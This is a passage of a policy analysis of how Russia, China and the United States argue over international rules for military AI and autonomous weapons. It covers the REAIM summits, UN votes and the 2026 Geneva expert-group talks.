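Mako tests Russia's claims against its conduct in Ukraine. In 2025 Russia told the UN that its armed forces "adhere strictly" to humanitarian law. Those forces use small attack drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. The operator keeps control throughout and can call off the attack, as Russia's papers recommend, but Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians. Mako reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, and such casualties had risen by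 120 per cent in a year.

He concludes that weapons with AI have worsened compliance with the law. But people chose these targets, so the attacks are weak evidence about autonomy. They do show that neither human control nor existing law protects civilians from an army that intends to attack them. A new treaty might not stop such an army either. But Russia's government breaks current law, so its assurance that "faithful implementation" of that law will deal with every concern is hard to accept.

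Russia does not consider existing law sufficient in every field. Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, told the First Committee that Russia was ready to discuss legally binding agreements on information security. Later in the speech he found "no convincing grounds" for more restrictions on weapons with AI. He did not explain why information security needs new law but these weapons do not.

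Russia also argues that states cannot sensibly restrict something they have not defined. In 2024 it defined a lethal autonomous weapon as "a fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that works "without any involvement of the operator". Like the defence ministry's earlier working definition, this leaves out loitering munitions, such as the Lancet that Russian forces use in Ukraine. It may also leave out any weapon with an operator ready to step in, and Russia says autonomous weapons should have such an operator.

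For military AI as a whole, Russia has proposed only conditions for a definition, much like those it set for autonomous weapons in 2018. One is that the definition should not rest on a weapon's functions alone. Russia is right that the term is very broad, and a ban on everything from supply software to target selection would be absurd. But the lack of a definition is a better argument against bans than against guidelines. By Russia's own account, humanitarian law applies in full to these undefined weapons, and if a legal duty can apply without a definition, so can advice to test the weapons properly. The expert group in Geneva also decides by consensus, so it cannot adopt a definition until Russia agrees.

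### Who decides what is "responsible"?

Russia has repeatedly objected to the word "responsible", the first word in the full name of the REAIM summits. In 2025 it wrote that the concept, which it attributed to Western states, used "quite controversial criteria unknown to international law". In 2026 it asked who decides, and by what criteria, whether a state's use of AI is responsible. Its deputy ambassador to the UN, whom TASS identifies as Dmitry Polyansky, made the same objection to the Security Council on 24 September 2025. According to the UN transcript, he said the rules currently proposed divide uses of AI "into good and bad".

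Russia is correct that no treaty defines responsible use of AI. Its worry about who will judge what is responsible also has some basis, since the Seoul Blueprint refers to "irresponsible actors" without specifying who they are. Russia's own list of precautions mentions only "non-state actors who could use them for illegal purposes".

The declarations appoint no one to judge compliance, so each endorsing government decides what the principles require of it and how much to publish. Russia claims the same discretion over human control. It also uses loose standards when they suit it, such as a "reasonable balance" between humanitarian and defence interests, or "legitimate innovation". Humanitarian law depends on such words too. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm to civilians, and lawyers have worked out what these terms mean through decades of practice and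 dispute. The meaning of "responsible" could be worked out in the same way, though Russia may be hoping to prevent that.

### The complaint about the summits

Russia calls the REAIM summits "destructive". It believes a small circle of states uses them to work out standards and will then present these to everyone else as "ready-made solutions". Vorontsov spoke of arrangements made "behind closed doors" and of biased reports from expert bodies set up in the same way. He didn't name the bodies, but he probably meant the Global Commission that the Dutch government had announced at the first summit. The commission presented its final report on the day of the Security Council debate, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

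Events partly support Russia's account. A month after the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea took a resolution to the General Assembly that contained some of the Blueprint's phrases. Russia, which had been shut out of the summit, then had to vote on language that others had settled there. A state has a fair claim to be heard while others write norms that may one day apply to it. The organisers had a good reason to exclude Russia, but that does not make its criticism of the procedure false. Talks on military AI are also unlikely to influence an army that is using it in a major war if they leave that army out.

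Russia's 2025 complaint that such discussions took place without "the vast majority of the UN Member States" is weaker on the facts. Lee reported that 96 countries, about half the UN's membership, had government representatives in Seoul. Attendance figures cannot settle Polyansky's claim that most developing countries had received no invitation, but Kenya was one of the hosts. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) adds that India and Israel attended but declined to sign, so attending did not commit a country to the summit's text.

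Russia's votes in the General Assembly are the best test of its complaint about exclusion, because no state can exclude another there. Russia voted against the first resolution on military AI in 2024. It also opposed the next one, which the First Committee approved in November 2025 by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Exclusion may explain Russia's hostility to the summits and to language that came from them, but in the Assembly Russia had the equal participation it says it wants.

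### Consensus as a principle and as a veto

Russia wants two bodies to handle military AI. One is the expert group in Geneva, for which it requested a new mandate after 2026. The other is the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members discuss arms control and can agree on recommendations. Both work by consensus.

There is a respectable case for keeping the talks in the Geneva group. Limits on a weapon achieve little if the states that own it reject them, and the group includes the main developers. It adopted the 2019 principles by consensus, and Russia says its legislation fully reflects them. Mako notes that the United States has also warned against moving talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW.

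Russia's choice of forum is harder to explain by a wish for inclusion. The General Assembly has 193 members and the CCW has 128 parties, yet Russia prefers the CCW. In 2024 it called moving the discussion of autonomous weapons to any other platform, "including the UN", "counterproductive". Russia also recommends the Disarmament Commission, which has the same members as the Assembly, while voting against the Assembly's resolutions. A single objection can block the Commission, and its authority is only advisory.

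A treaty binds only the states that join it, so Russia could avoid unwanted duties by staying out. The consensus rule also gives it a veto, so it can stop the other members from concluding an agreement in that forum.

Russia extends the rule to what states may discuss. In June 2026 it asked that the list of topics be based on documents "supported by all States". It named several that failed this test, including the Pact for the Future (a broad UN agreement of 2024) and Resolution 79/239 on military AI. Only Russia and North Korea had opposed that resolution in the General Assembly. By Russia's standard, their opposition was enough to disqualify a text that most states supported.

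Two other choices are harder to explain if Russia cares only about its veto. Russia has a veto in the Security Council, but Polyansky did not want the Council to deal with AI, citing an "unnatural overrepresentation of Western states". However, the veto lets Russia block the Council's resolutions but not its debates. Russia also rejected an open-ended working group, a UN body that any member can join, although such a group could decide by consensus. It argued that governments would first have to negotiate the procedures and that the UN was short of money.

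The money problem is real, but eight months earlier Vorontsov had praised another open-ended working group, on information security, as one of the most efficient in the UN's history. It had produced four consensus reports, and he was proud that Russia had started it. Russia also ruled out the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body in Geneva, because disagreement over its programme of work had long stalled it. Russia therefore seems to want to keep a veto and to avoid a new process dedicated to military AI whose agenda other states would set.

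### How much of this is the race argument

Russia comes closest to the race argument when it claims that "responsible" standards would "consolidate the leading positions of a certain group of countries". It wrote in 2026 that those countries would keep complete freedom of action while the standards held back technology in "undesirable" ones. This is close to the race argument's conclusion that limits slow only the side that keeps them, but Russia gives a different reason. It expects the rival to write rules that suit itself, whereas people who make the race argument expect the rival to cheat.

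That is plausible, because the Political Declaration drew heavily on the Pentagon's own practice, and a country with fewer engineers and test ranges might find the same measures expensive. But a text could not hold Russia back while leaving the United States complete freedom, since the same terms would apply to every signatory, unless those terms were aimed at latecomers.

Export controls are one-sided, and Russia's 2026 paper opposes "discriminatory" ones. Western governments have imposed them on Russia without needing a declaration on military AI. By the autumn of 2025, Washington was also unlikely to lead a campaign to impose international rules. In the Security Council debate, the American representative said his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control".

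Russia asks for equal access to AI and for transfers of technology, especially to developing countries. It also considers any restriction that impedes "legitimate innovation and technological progress" unacceptable. If it feared a lasting Western lead, it could have proposed limits that would constrain the leaders most, as China did when it asked states not to seek absolute military advantage. Russia argues that AI is neutral, so governments should discuss how armed forces use it and leave the technology itself alone. The declarations already mostly do this, and the Blueprint expressly protects research and development.

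Polyansky's speech to the Security Council is hard to reconcile with this defence of free development. He warned about a drive to outpace rivals in "a still unknown and uncontrolled technology" without matching efforts to make it safe. He said that such a race, like the arms race, could "pose an existential risk to humanity's future" and that nobody fully understood the dangers. These are reasons for rivals to slow down together, but he did not propose that. He supported the UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI, called for universal agreements, and thought it premature to move questions of military AI to the Council. A month later Vorontsov opposed any further restriction on weapons with AI.

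The two speeches do not directly contradict each other, because Polyansky was talking about AI in general. But Russia also argues that rules on weapons could hold back civilian AI, because both use the same technology. If they do share it, a careless race in one is dangerous for the other. Russia also has little to lose by criticising the race, because it is behind the countries it blames for going too fast.

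Kozyulin states the premises that the official papers leave out. He says that states cannot ban autonomous weapons or stop their development because of a lack of trust, the impossibility of verification, limited radio links and electronic warfare. The first two reasons belong to the race argument. The other two concern the battlefield, where a drone that loses contact with its operator must navigate on its own or fail. He also calculates that American spending on military research grew by 129 per cent between 2010 and 2024, while the whole military budget grew by 26 per cent.

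Kozyulin's slides are useful evidence of how people near the foreign ministry think, but they are not a statement of policy. He makes a serious mistake in them, writing that the United States opposed Resolution 79/239 and China abstained, when both voted for it. He ends by asking whether existing law is sufficient or states need binding rules, a question Russia treats as settled in its papers.

Russia's own position helps make his point about verification true. It wants every exchange of information to be voluntary and rejects "arbitrary international oversight". A government that took the danger of a race seriously, and believed distrust was driving it, would have reason to look for forms of verification it could accept. Russia lists transparency and confidence-building measures among possible topics for discussion, but its papers propose no way for one state to inspect another.

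### What analysts infer about Russia's motives

The war in Ukraine has made autonomy more valuable to Russia. In *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, Sokolov describes the V2U, a Russian drone that can navigate without satellite signals and coordinate its movements with others. A source in the Russian defence industry told state media that all new models in the combat zone lock on to targets automatically and reach them "without operator participation". Sokolov is a Ukrainian analyst in Kyiv, and his Russian source had an obvious reason to boast, so this may not be true of all new models.

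If the description is even roughly right, the weapon conflicts with one of Russia's own recommendations. Russia's papers list emergency termination on the operator's command among the useful precautions, but an operator who has lost contact with a drone cannot stop it. A treaty that made this precaution compulsory might take away a weapon that Russia is using now. The declarations do not make it compulsory, so the war explains Russia's resistance to a treaty better than it explains its resistance to the summits. Russia had also opposed new rules for years before the full-scale invasion.

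Technological weakness is a second likely motive. Sokolov cites an assessment by a centre at Russia's Higher School of Economics that the country is three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. Russian industry hopes to master 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by 2030. The leading AI companies use 3-nanometre chips. The AI platform that its maker calls Russia's most powerful is designed to hold up to 20 processors from the American company NVIDIA, which are illegal to export to Russia. This dependence gives Moscow a strong reason to oppose export controls and any standard that might justify them. Russia still plans to use AI in nuclear forces, air defence and command systems under its state armaments programme for 2027 to 2036.

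In CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), Samuel Bendett warns that the further Russia believes it has fallen behind, the more vulnerable it may feel, and the more risk it may take in deploying AI to keep up. He acknowledges that outsiders have trouble establishing what Russia uses in combat. He also notes that in March 2023 Russia made public at the UN its 2022 concept for weapons with AI, which other researchers had thought was secret. Russia is therefore willing to disclose some of its policy when it can choose the time and place.

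Specialists in Russian foreign policy also point to status. They say Moscow wants other great powers to treat it as an equal and resents rules that those powers write without it. Russia's own wording gives this some support. When it complained in 2025 that the summits left out the main developers of weapons with AI, it added "including the Russian Federation". Russia has only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly, but it can block any decision in a body that works by consensus.

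Status, military interest and fear of falling behind would all lead Russia to prefer Geneva, so its choice of forum cannot show which matters most. A government that cared only about its weapons programmes could ignore texts without legal force, or sign them and carry on. Russia has instead voted against them, requested separate votes on individual paragraphs and written long papers against the word "responsible". This effort suggests that it is also contesting who writes the rules, including rules it could easily follow.

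## China's stated reasons, and what analysts add

Russia has argued against the summits and their vocabulary in long papers. China has mostly restated its own principles, and its main submission to the UN on military AI does not mention the summits or the Political Declaration. To work out why China declined particular texts, outsiders have to look at what it asks for, how it votes and what analysts infer.

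### What China asks for

China answered the UN Secretary-General's request for views on military AI in April 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (2025), listed the same five principles that the Chinese delegation had presented in Seoul:

- Prudence and responsibility: countries, especially major ones, should not use AI to seek "absolute military advantage" or to undermine the legitimate security interests of others.
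- A people-centred approach: humans bear final responsibility, weapons stay under human control, and military AI respects human dignity and human rights.
- "AI for Good": military AI should help to maintain peace, comply with humanitarian law and reduce civilian casualties.
- Agile governance: states should assess risks early, train personnel and limit the spread of dangerous systems without hindering innovation or peaceful uses.
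- Multilateralism: the United Nations should play its "due role", and rules should rest on broad participation and extensive consensus.

The ministry's most concrete idea in this paper was to test and assess systems according to risk, with stricter management for riskier ones. Software that plans lorry routes would presumably face lighter checks than software that picks targets. The ministry did not ask for a treaty or a specific ban, and each country would write its own laws to suit its "national conditions". The ministry also did not explain who would define the levels of risk or whether other states could see the test results.

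In 2021, China first asked states to give up "absolute" advantage, a term it still has not defined. If China keeps narrowing the gap with the United States as quickly as Yuan believes it is, such a rule could eventually restrict China too.

At A Coruña in February 2026, the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, told countries to abandon their "obsession" with absolute advantage, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which Geopolitechs published in English. The ministry added that China would advance "military intelligentization", stay out of any AI arms race and keep its policy transparent. Other governments cannot check the arms race promise because China did not name a programme or level of spending that would break it.

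Chinese officials often speak of human control but define it loosely. Yuan quotes a government white paper of November 2025, which requires human control over all relevant weapons "to prevent unauthorized actions". In March 2026 the defence ministry used the same principle to criticise the United States. Reporters had asked about American demands that technology companies allow the military unrestricted use of their AI, and about the use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). None of these statements specifies when a person must step in. Under this wording, an officer who approved a hundred computer-selected targets in a minute could claim to be in control.

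China's complaints about technology barriers appear mainly in its speeches. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, told the First Committee that regulating military AI would build trust and help prevent an arms race. He also promoted China's own resolution on peaceful uses of technology, which urges states to lift "undue export control measures" and which, he said, most developing countries support. China has its own interest in lifting such controls, because the United States restricts its access to advanced chips, which can train both civilian and military models. Shen also attacked "the house rules of a few countries" and insisted on consensus without exception, but those remarks concerned cyberspace, so they are only indirect evidence of what China thinks about military AI.

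Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) summarises a speech Shen gave in Geneva in June 2026. Shen called the military use of AI an irreversible trend and asked for a "consensus-based governance framework with universal participation". The "extensive consensus" of the 2025 paper could mean less than unanimity. If China now means unanimity, any one state could block the rules China is asking for.

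### Where China gave a reason and where it gave none

The foreign ministry gave no reason for declining the Seoul Blueprint, as Fox News (2024) noted after the briefing by its spokesperson, Mao Ning.

The ministry's account of the A Coruña summit covers Li's speech and China's policies but again gives no reason for declining the text. Another spokesperson, Lin Jian, held press conferences on the day the summit closed and the day after. Neither *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 5, 2026* nor *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 6, 2026* contains a question or remark about the text.

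On 5 February, however, Lin said China would not join nuclear disarmament talks for the time being because its nuclear strength was "by no means at the same level" as that of the United States or Russia. The ministry is therefore willing to say openly that China is too far behind to accept limits, but it has not said this about military AI.

The closest thing to an official reason is China's general objection to exclusive groups. This could explain why it declined the Political Declaration. It is a weaker explanation for China's conduct at the REAIM summits, because China attended all three and endorsed the first text.

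In October 2023, between the meetings in The Hague and Seoul, Xi Jinping put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative, which includes a call for prudence in military AI. When a Chinese broadcaster asked Mao about Seoul eleven months later, she began with this initiative, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript. Having a new document of its own to promote may have made China less willing to endorse other countries' documents, although it endorsed the Dutch and Korean text in The Hague when it already had its 2021 paper to promote.

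### How analysts explain the refusals

Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, gave the fullest Chinese explanation after A Coruña, and Geopolitechs summarised it in English. Beijing Daily is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Beijing committee, so the article is unlikely to contradict the government's views, but it is not an official statement of them.

Jin thinks China had doubts about vague principles such as "responsible use" and about provisions that might contain ideological bias. Neither doubt concerns a race. The complaint about vagueness is hard to reconcile with China's endorsement of the Call to Action, which was vaguer than the later texts. China's own call for a "prudent and responsible approach" is no more precise.

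A related objection is that the text did nothing to offset the advantage of states that developed military AI early, so it might entrench Western dominance. This is only partly the race argument because, as in Russia's similar complaint, the danger comes from biased rules and not from a rival that cheats.

Jin also makes the race argument, writing that China is catching up quickly and needs "strategic space" to research, develop and deploy military AI. That argument rests on the first premise, that a lead in military AI is worth a great deal. Jin adds two difficulties that China and the United States share. Military AI involves so many secrets that states can hardly verify whether others are keeping the rules, and each side fears that its adversary will "free-ride" or break its word. Jin calls this "a classic prisoner's dilemma". These are good reasons to hesitate over a treaty, but the A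 Coruña text contained no limits that a rival could evade.

Jin's last explanation is that both countries considered the declaration incomplete, non-binding and hardly worth signing. This is almost the opposite of the claim that it would restrict China's development.

Foreign analysts, like those Wang consulted about the Political Declaration, put more weight on freedom of action. Yuan calls China's position "ambivalent" and cites WooJoo Hong, among others, for the view that Beijing wants maximum flexibility to develop military AI and compete with the United States. This is also a form of the race argument, because the reason for staying flexible is competition.

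Yuan's survey of Chinese military writing suggests a different motive. Chinese analysts expect major powers to develop AI that can find a rival's nuclear launchers even if none of them plans to strike first, because each suspects the others of seeking an advantage. This explanation, known as the security dilemma, leaves more room for states to reassure each other than the race argument does.

Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also emphasises distrust. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) argues that China and the United States have a special responsibility to govern military AI and keep it from harming civilians, but that their strategic rivalry hinders genuine dialogue. If Xiao is right, a better-drafted summit text would not have been enough to get China to join.

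### Does China want limits, or only talks?

China may want real limits and be waiting for a forum it trusts, or it may want to keep talking without accepting any. Its endorsement of the Call to Action in The Hague doesn't show which. China was willing to act outside the UN that time, but the document set no limits, so a government that wanted only talks could have endorsed it too.

China says it wants the rules made at the UN, so its votes there are a better test. It voted for the 2024 resolution on military AI and did not oppose the one in 2025, but these texts led only to a report and three days of discussion. The Assembly went further in Resolution 80/57, on autonomous weapons, which called on the members of the CCW to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations. China had been asking for a treaty on these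 weapons since 2016, yet it abstained, along with Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

That September, China had also stayed out of Brazil's joint statement supporting negotiations. Bruun and colleagues list Pakistan, one of China's closest partners, among the supporters, but not China. Distrust of the Geneva group cannot easily explain China's absence, because China proposed its own protocol there and could block any result it disliked under the consensus rule.

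A Chinese diplomat could fairly defend China's position as consistent, because the draft under discussion covers far more weapons than China ever offered to ban. But China has offered little, since its proposed ban applies only to weapons with all five features and does not cover development or production.

The vote on AI in nuclear command reflects better on China. Resolution 80/23 demanded human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system, including its communications. The principle Xi had accepted in Lima in 2024 was narrower and covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China abstained, as did India and Pakistan, while the other four permanent members of the Security Council (Britain, France, Russia and the United States) voted against, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*.

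China has called for restraint in building AI weapons as well as in using them, and Yuan quotes its delegation urging restraint in their development at the First Committee in October 2025. Yuan also credits China with promoting agreements between countries not to use AI-enabled weapons against each other's "strategic assets", which would include nuclear forces. Such an agreement would be a real limit and help to protect China's smaller arsenal. However, Yuan's source for this claim is the 2021 position paper, whose language about restraint was much more general.

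China has proposed a legal ban, though a narrow one, so it is unfair to say that it wants only talks. Distrust of the summits cannot fully explain its position, because it has been just as cautious about texts with strict requirements at the UN and in Geneva. It seems most willing to support rules that would hold back the leading power while leaving others room to catch up. That preference may be sincere, since governments often want rules that benefit them. China would show stronger commitment if it offered to give up a weapon that its army is building, or to let other states check that it had done so, but its submissions and speeches of 2025 and 2026 contain no such offer.

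### How close China and Russia are

Russian and Chinese officials have consulted each other on military AI at least twice, including in Beijing in early February 2024. The Russian foreign ministry said those talks confirmed that the two countries' approaches were similar, according to TASS's *Russia, China discussed approaches to military application of AI*. The South China Morning Post's *Russia and China compare notes on 'military use of artificial intelligence'* reported that the two sides also agreed to coordinate more closely in the Group of Governmental Experts. The Decoder's *Russia and China discuss military use of artificial intelligence* noted that China's statement on the talks did not mention military AI.

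Russian and Chinese officials met again in Moscow on 20 November 2025. Konstantin Vorontsov, who had argued against further restrictions at the UN the month before, led the Russian side. Li Chijiang, who would go to A Coruña less than three months later, led the Chinese side. TASS's *Russia, China hold consultations on military applications of AI* quotes the Russian ministry as reporting "a high level of mutual understanding" and says the talks paid particular attention to cooperation in the Geneva group. Eleven days later, Russia voted against all three General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, military AI and AI in nuclear command, while China voted against none of them.

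Both accounts of the talks are Russian, and Russia had reason to stress its closeness to China because it had few allies in these votes. China itself endorsed a similar message in a joint statement with Russia in May 2026. As quoted in TASS's *Russia, China oppose use of AI by individual countries to maintain dominance*, the two governments opposed the use of AI as "a geopolitical tool to maintain a dominant position" and repeated their intention to cooperate on the military application of AI, both bilaterally and in international forums. The quoted passage does not make clear whether this means coordinating their diplomacy or developing technology together.

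Russia and China both dislike American dominance. They also object to export controls, present themselves as defenders of developing countries' access to technology, and want each state to decide how it carries out its obligations. In Geneva, both insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Their recent papers, statements and votes show that they disagree on several other points.

| Question | China | Russia |
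|---|---|---|
| New binding rules | Has proposed a narrow ban on using some autonomous weapons | Opposes them |
| "Responsible" military AI | Uses the term in its own proposals | Rejects the concept |
| Human dignity and human rights | Military AI should respect and protect them | "Inappropriate" as a topic for the talks |
| Human control | Over all relevant weapons | Accepted, but not necessarily direct |
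| Forum | The UN and "inclusive platforms" | The Geneva group and the UN Disarmament Commission |
| Export controls | States should lift "undue" ones | Opposes "discriminatory" ones |
| UN resolutions on military AI, 2024 and 2025 | For the first, not against the second | Against both |

Russia and China disagree in substance over the word "responsible". In June 2026, Russia attacked the concept in its paper for the Geneva exchanges, while Shen told the same meeting that the responsible military use of AI mattered for the security of all humanity. China also resents rules that others write, so it could have made Russia's objection, but it has instead tried to define the word in its own way.

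The largest difference is over new law. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants in the June exchanges considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures". In its paper, Russia also called it premature even to start discussing prohibitions, although China had proposed one in 2022.

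CISS (2026), a security studies centre at Tsinghua, describes a 2026 seminar where Chinese experts debated whether existing law can regulate military AI effectively and whether the duty to review new weapons applies to autonomous ones. The Russian government answers yes to both. An academic seminar does not set Chinese policy, but the debate suggests that Chinese experts do not simply share Russia's view.

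Russia and China do agree on new law for outer space. They proposed a treaty against weapons there in 2008 and still promote it. Their disagreement about autonomous weapons may have more to do with their different circumstances. Russia is fighting a war in which it uses drones with some autonomy, and the summit hosts have excluded it. China is not at war, is invited to the summits, and wants the support of developing countries, most of which voted for the resolutions on military AI.

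So far China has lost nothing from the disagreement. Russia can block a treaty in the Geneva group by itself, so China can support one in principle without accepting its terms. How much China would give up for an agreement will become clear only if Russia and the other opponents stop blocking one.

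## November 2025 to November 2026: the United States refuses too, and the Geneva talks stall

By the end of 2025 those opponents included the United States. In 2023 and 2024 it had launched the Political Declaration, endorsed both summit texts and voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI. Between November 2025 and November 2026 it voted against three such resolutions, declined to endorse the third summit text, stayed away from the UN's first meeting on military AI and joined Russia in cutting safeguards from a draft on autonomous weapons. The main change was in its attitude to voluntary rules, since it had opposed a treaty on these weapons since at least 2018.

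### The General Assembly votes of late 2025

On 6 November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee voted on a second military AI resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea. The sponsors wanted states to address the technology's opportunities and challenges, and to hold three days of talks in 2026, which the UN's disarmament office would summarise. Klare reports 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, while Reaching Critical Will counted 163 in favour. The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December as Resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Since 2024, support had grown by eight votes and opposition had risen from two votes to five. The five opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

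Russia voted as it had the year before, for reasons given in its papers. The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Three days of talks and a summary are very far from centralized control. The delegation was objecting to where the process might end, and a government can reasonably refuse an early step if it is sure it dislikes the eventual outcome. But the United States had supported the first step in December 2024, under Joe Biden, when the outcome was no clearer. Donald Trump took office the following month.

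The resolution on AI in nuclear command divided states much more. The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Its supporters wanted states to study the dangers together and the nuclear powers to take immediate steps to ensure humans keep ultimate control. One danger Klare describes is that false or corrupted data could "poison" a command system and lead to a hasty decision to launch. The full Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 80/23, though Britain and France joined Russia and the United States in opposing it.

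RSIS finds these votes unsurprising, because states with nuclear weapons do not want anyone to set conditions on how they deploy them. This probably explains much of the pattern, and applies to American allies as much as to Russia. The explanation is less convincing for the United States, which had accepted human control in the Seoul Blueprint, in a passage that also covered more than the launch decision. But the Blueprint gave the nuclear powers no immediate task, and it may be that a government would rather state such a principle voluntarily than have 115 others vote for it.

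### The A Coruña summit

The third REAIM summit met on 4 and 5 February 2026, after a delay of some months, and RSIS thinks it lost momentum as a result. Of the 85 states present, 35 endorsed the "Pathways to Action" on the closing day, and the number had risen to 40 by 26 February. China and the United States both declined to endorse the text, and China repeated its own principles at the summit. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that both countries sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul.

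The document contains 20 principles. Dawn reported that endorsers affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, encouraged clear chains of command, and stressed risk assessments, robust testing and training for operators. Each of these has a close counterpart in the Political Declaration, which American officials had drafted three years earlier, so the United States could have signed without changing anything its armed forces did.

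According to RSIS, the text also included only two of the five core recommendations made in September 2025 by the Global Commission that the Dutch government had announced in The Hague. Endorsers agreed to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. They did not take up the commission's proposals for a permanent forum for dialogue, a central network of experts and a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

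The document does not include even a non-binding commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, though the Seoul text had one. In 2024 several outlets presented that passage as what China had refused. China also declined the 2026 document, which lacks it, so the nuclear passage was probably not China's main objection in Seoul.

Of the 85 states present, 45 had still not signed three weeks later. Most of them are not great powers, so the low number of endorsements needs its own explanation. Some delegates blamed the state of relations between the United States and Europe. RSIS mentions the war in Ukraine, disputes over regulating large technology companies and the fear that Washington might annex Greenland. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that such tensions might discourage endorsements because a government unsure of its standing with Washington will hesitate to sign a statement of principle that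 Washington could oppose.

That would fit the absence of Poland and the three Baltic states, which rely on American protection against Russia. But Ukraine relied on American help too, and it endorsed this text after not endorsing the Hague one. It was also fighting a war in which drones mattered more than in any before it. If fear of falling behind an enemy ruled out such principles, Ukraine should have been among the last to accept them, though it may have signed partly to please its European partners, whose support it also needs.

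### The June exchanges in Geneva

The talks under Resolution 80/58 ran from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were the first UN gathering on military AI. China and Russia took part. Klare reports that the United States did not attend.

Experts nevertheless cited American practice when they described how armed forces already use AI. One of their examples was the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help find targets in Iran during the American and Israeli air strikes of February to April. They also discussed decision-support systems, which recommend courses of action to a commander. Many participants worried that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement, and that errors could then kill civilians or escalate a war. Many speakers insisted that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

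Participants largely agreed that they should keep talking, but they agreed on little else. Even a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people did not win general support. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments spend the following months working out next steps for the General Assembly to consider in the autumn.

Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, thought the exchanges might grow into a permanent forum open to every state, which could replace the current patchwork of initiatives. They did not expect this to be easy, because many processes already existed and the great powers were reluctant to work on norms together.

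The race argument cannot explain why the United States stayed away from the three-day talks. Attending would not have committed it to anything, and a government that intends to race can still listen to others. Russia had also voted against the resolution, but it sent a delegation and a working paper. The American absence is easier to understand as a refusal to give credibility to a UN process, which the US delegation had objected to in November.

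### The September session of the expert group

The Group of Governmental Experts held the last session of its three-year mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Most of its members supported the chair's draft. On the final day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States now favoured something like guidelines and considered existing humanitarian law a sufficient framework, a view that Russia, India and Turkey shared. American diplomats had formally asked at least six countries for support.

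The Washington Post later reconstructed the last day from documents and from three people who knew about the closed discussions. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises its report. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as many other countries. They obtained the removal of three provisions:

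- Autonomous weapons would have had to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner.
- States would have had to take ethical considerations into account when using them.
- Humans would have had to review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, found that the final report also omits the draft's references to the design and development of the weapons, and to explainability and traceability. It also found that the report refers to humanitarian law where the draft referred to international law in general, which includes human rights law.

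Under the final report, human control and judgement are still necessary for obeying the law, and weapons that cannot operate within it are still restricted. The deletions make the clearest difference to the review of targets. Suppose software marks a building as an enemy command post. The deleted provision would have required a person to check that particular building before anyone attacked it. Without the provision, a government can argue that an officer exercised control hours earlier by approving an area and a type of target.

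The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. A week later its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to diplomats preparing the CCW's review conference. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he called the agreed elements "a monumental result" after 30 days of formal meetings in three years. They include a description of the weapons concerned, measures to reduce risk, and a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Austria's delegate called the outcome "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

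Russia's role was predictable, since it had attacked most of the deleted terms in its papers. The American role is more surprising, because in the Seoul Blueprint the United States had accepted that safeguards should make military AI reliable and that personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what it does. Two years later, its diplomats helped to delete much the same ideas from the Geneva text. They had one good reason to treat the two texts differently, which is that the Geneva elements, unlike the Blueprint, might one day become a treaty. A government can support reliability as an aim and still not want a court or a rival to decide whether its weapons are reliable enough.

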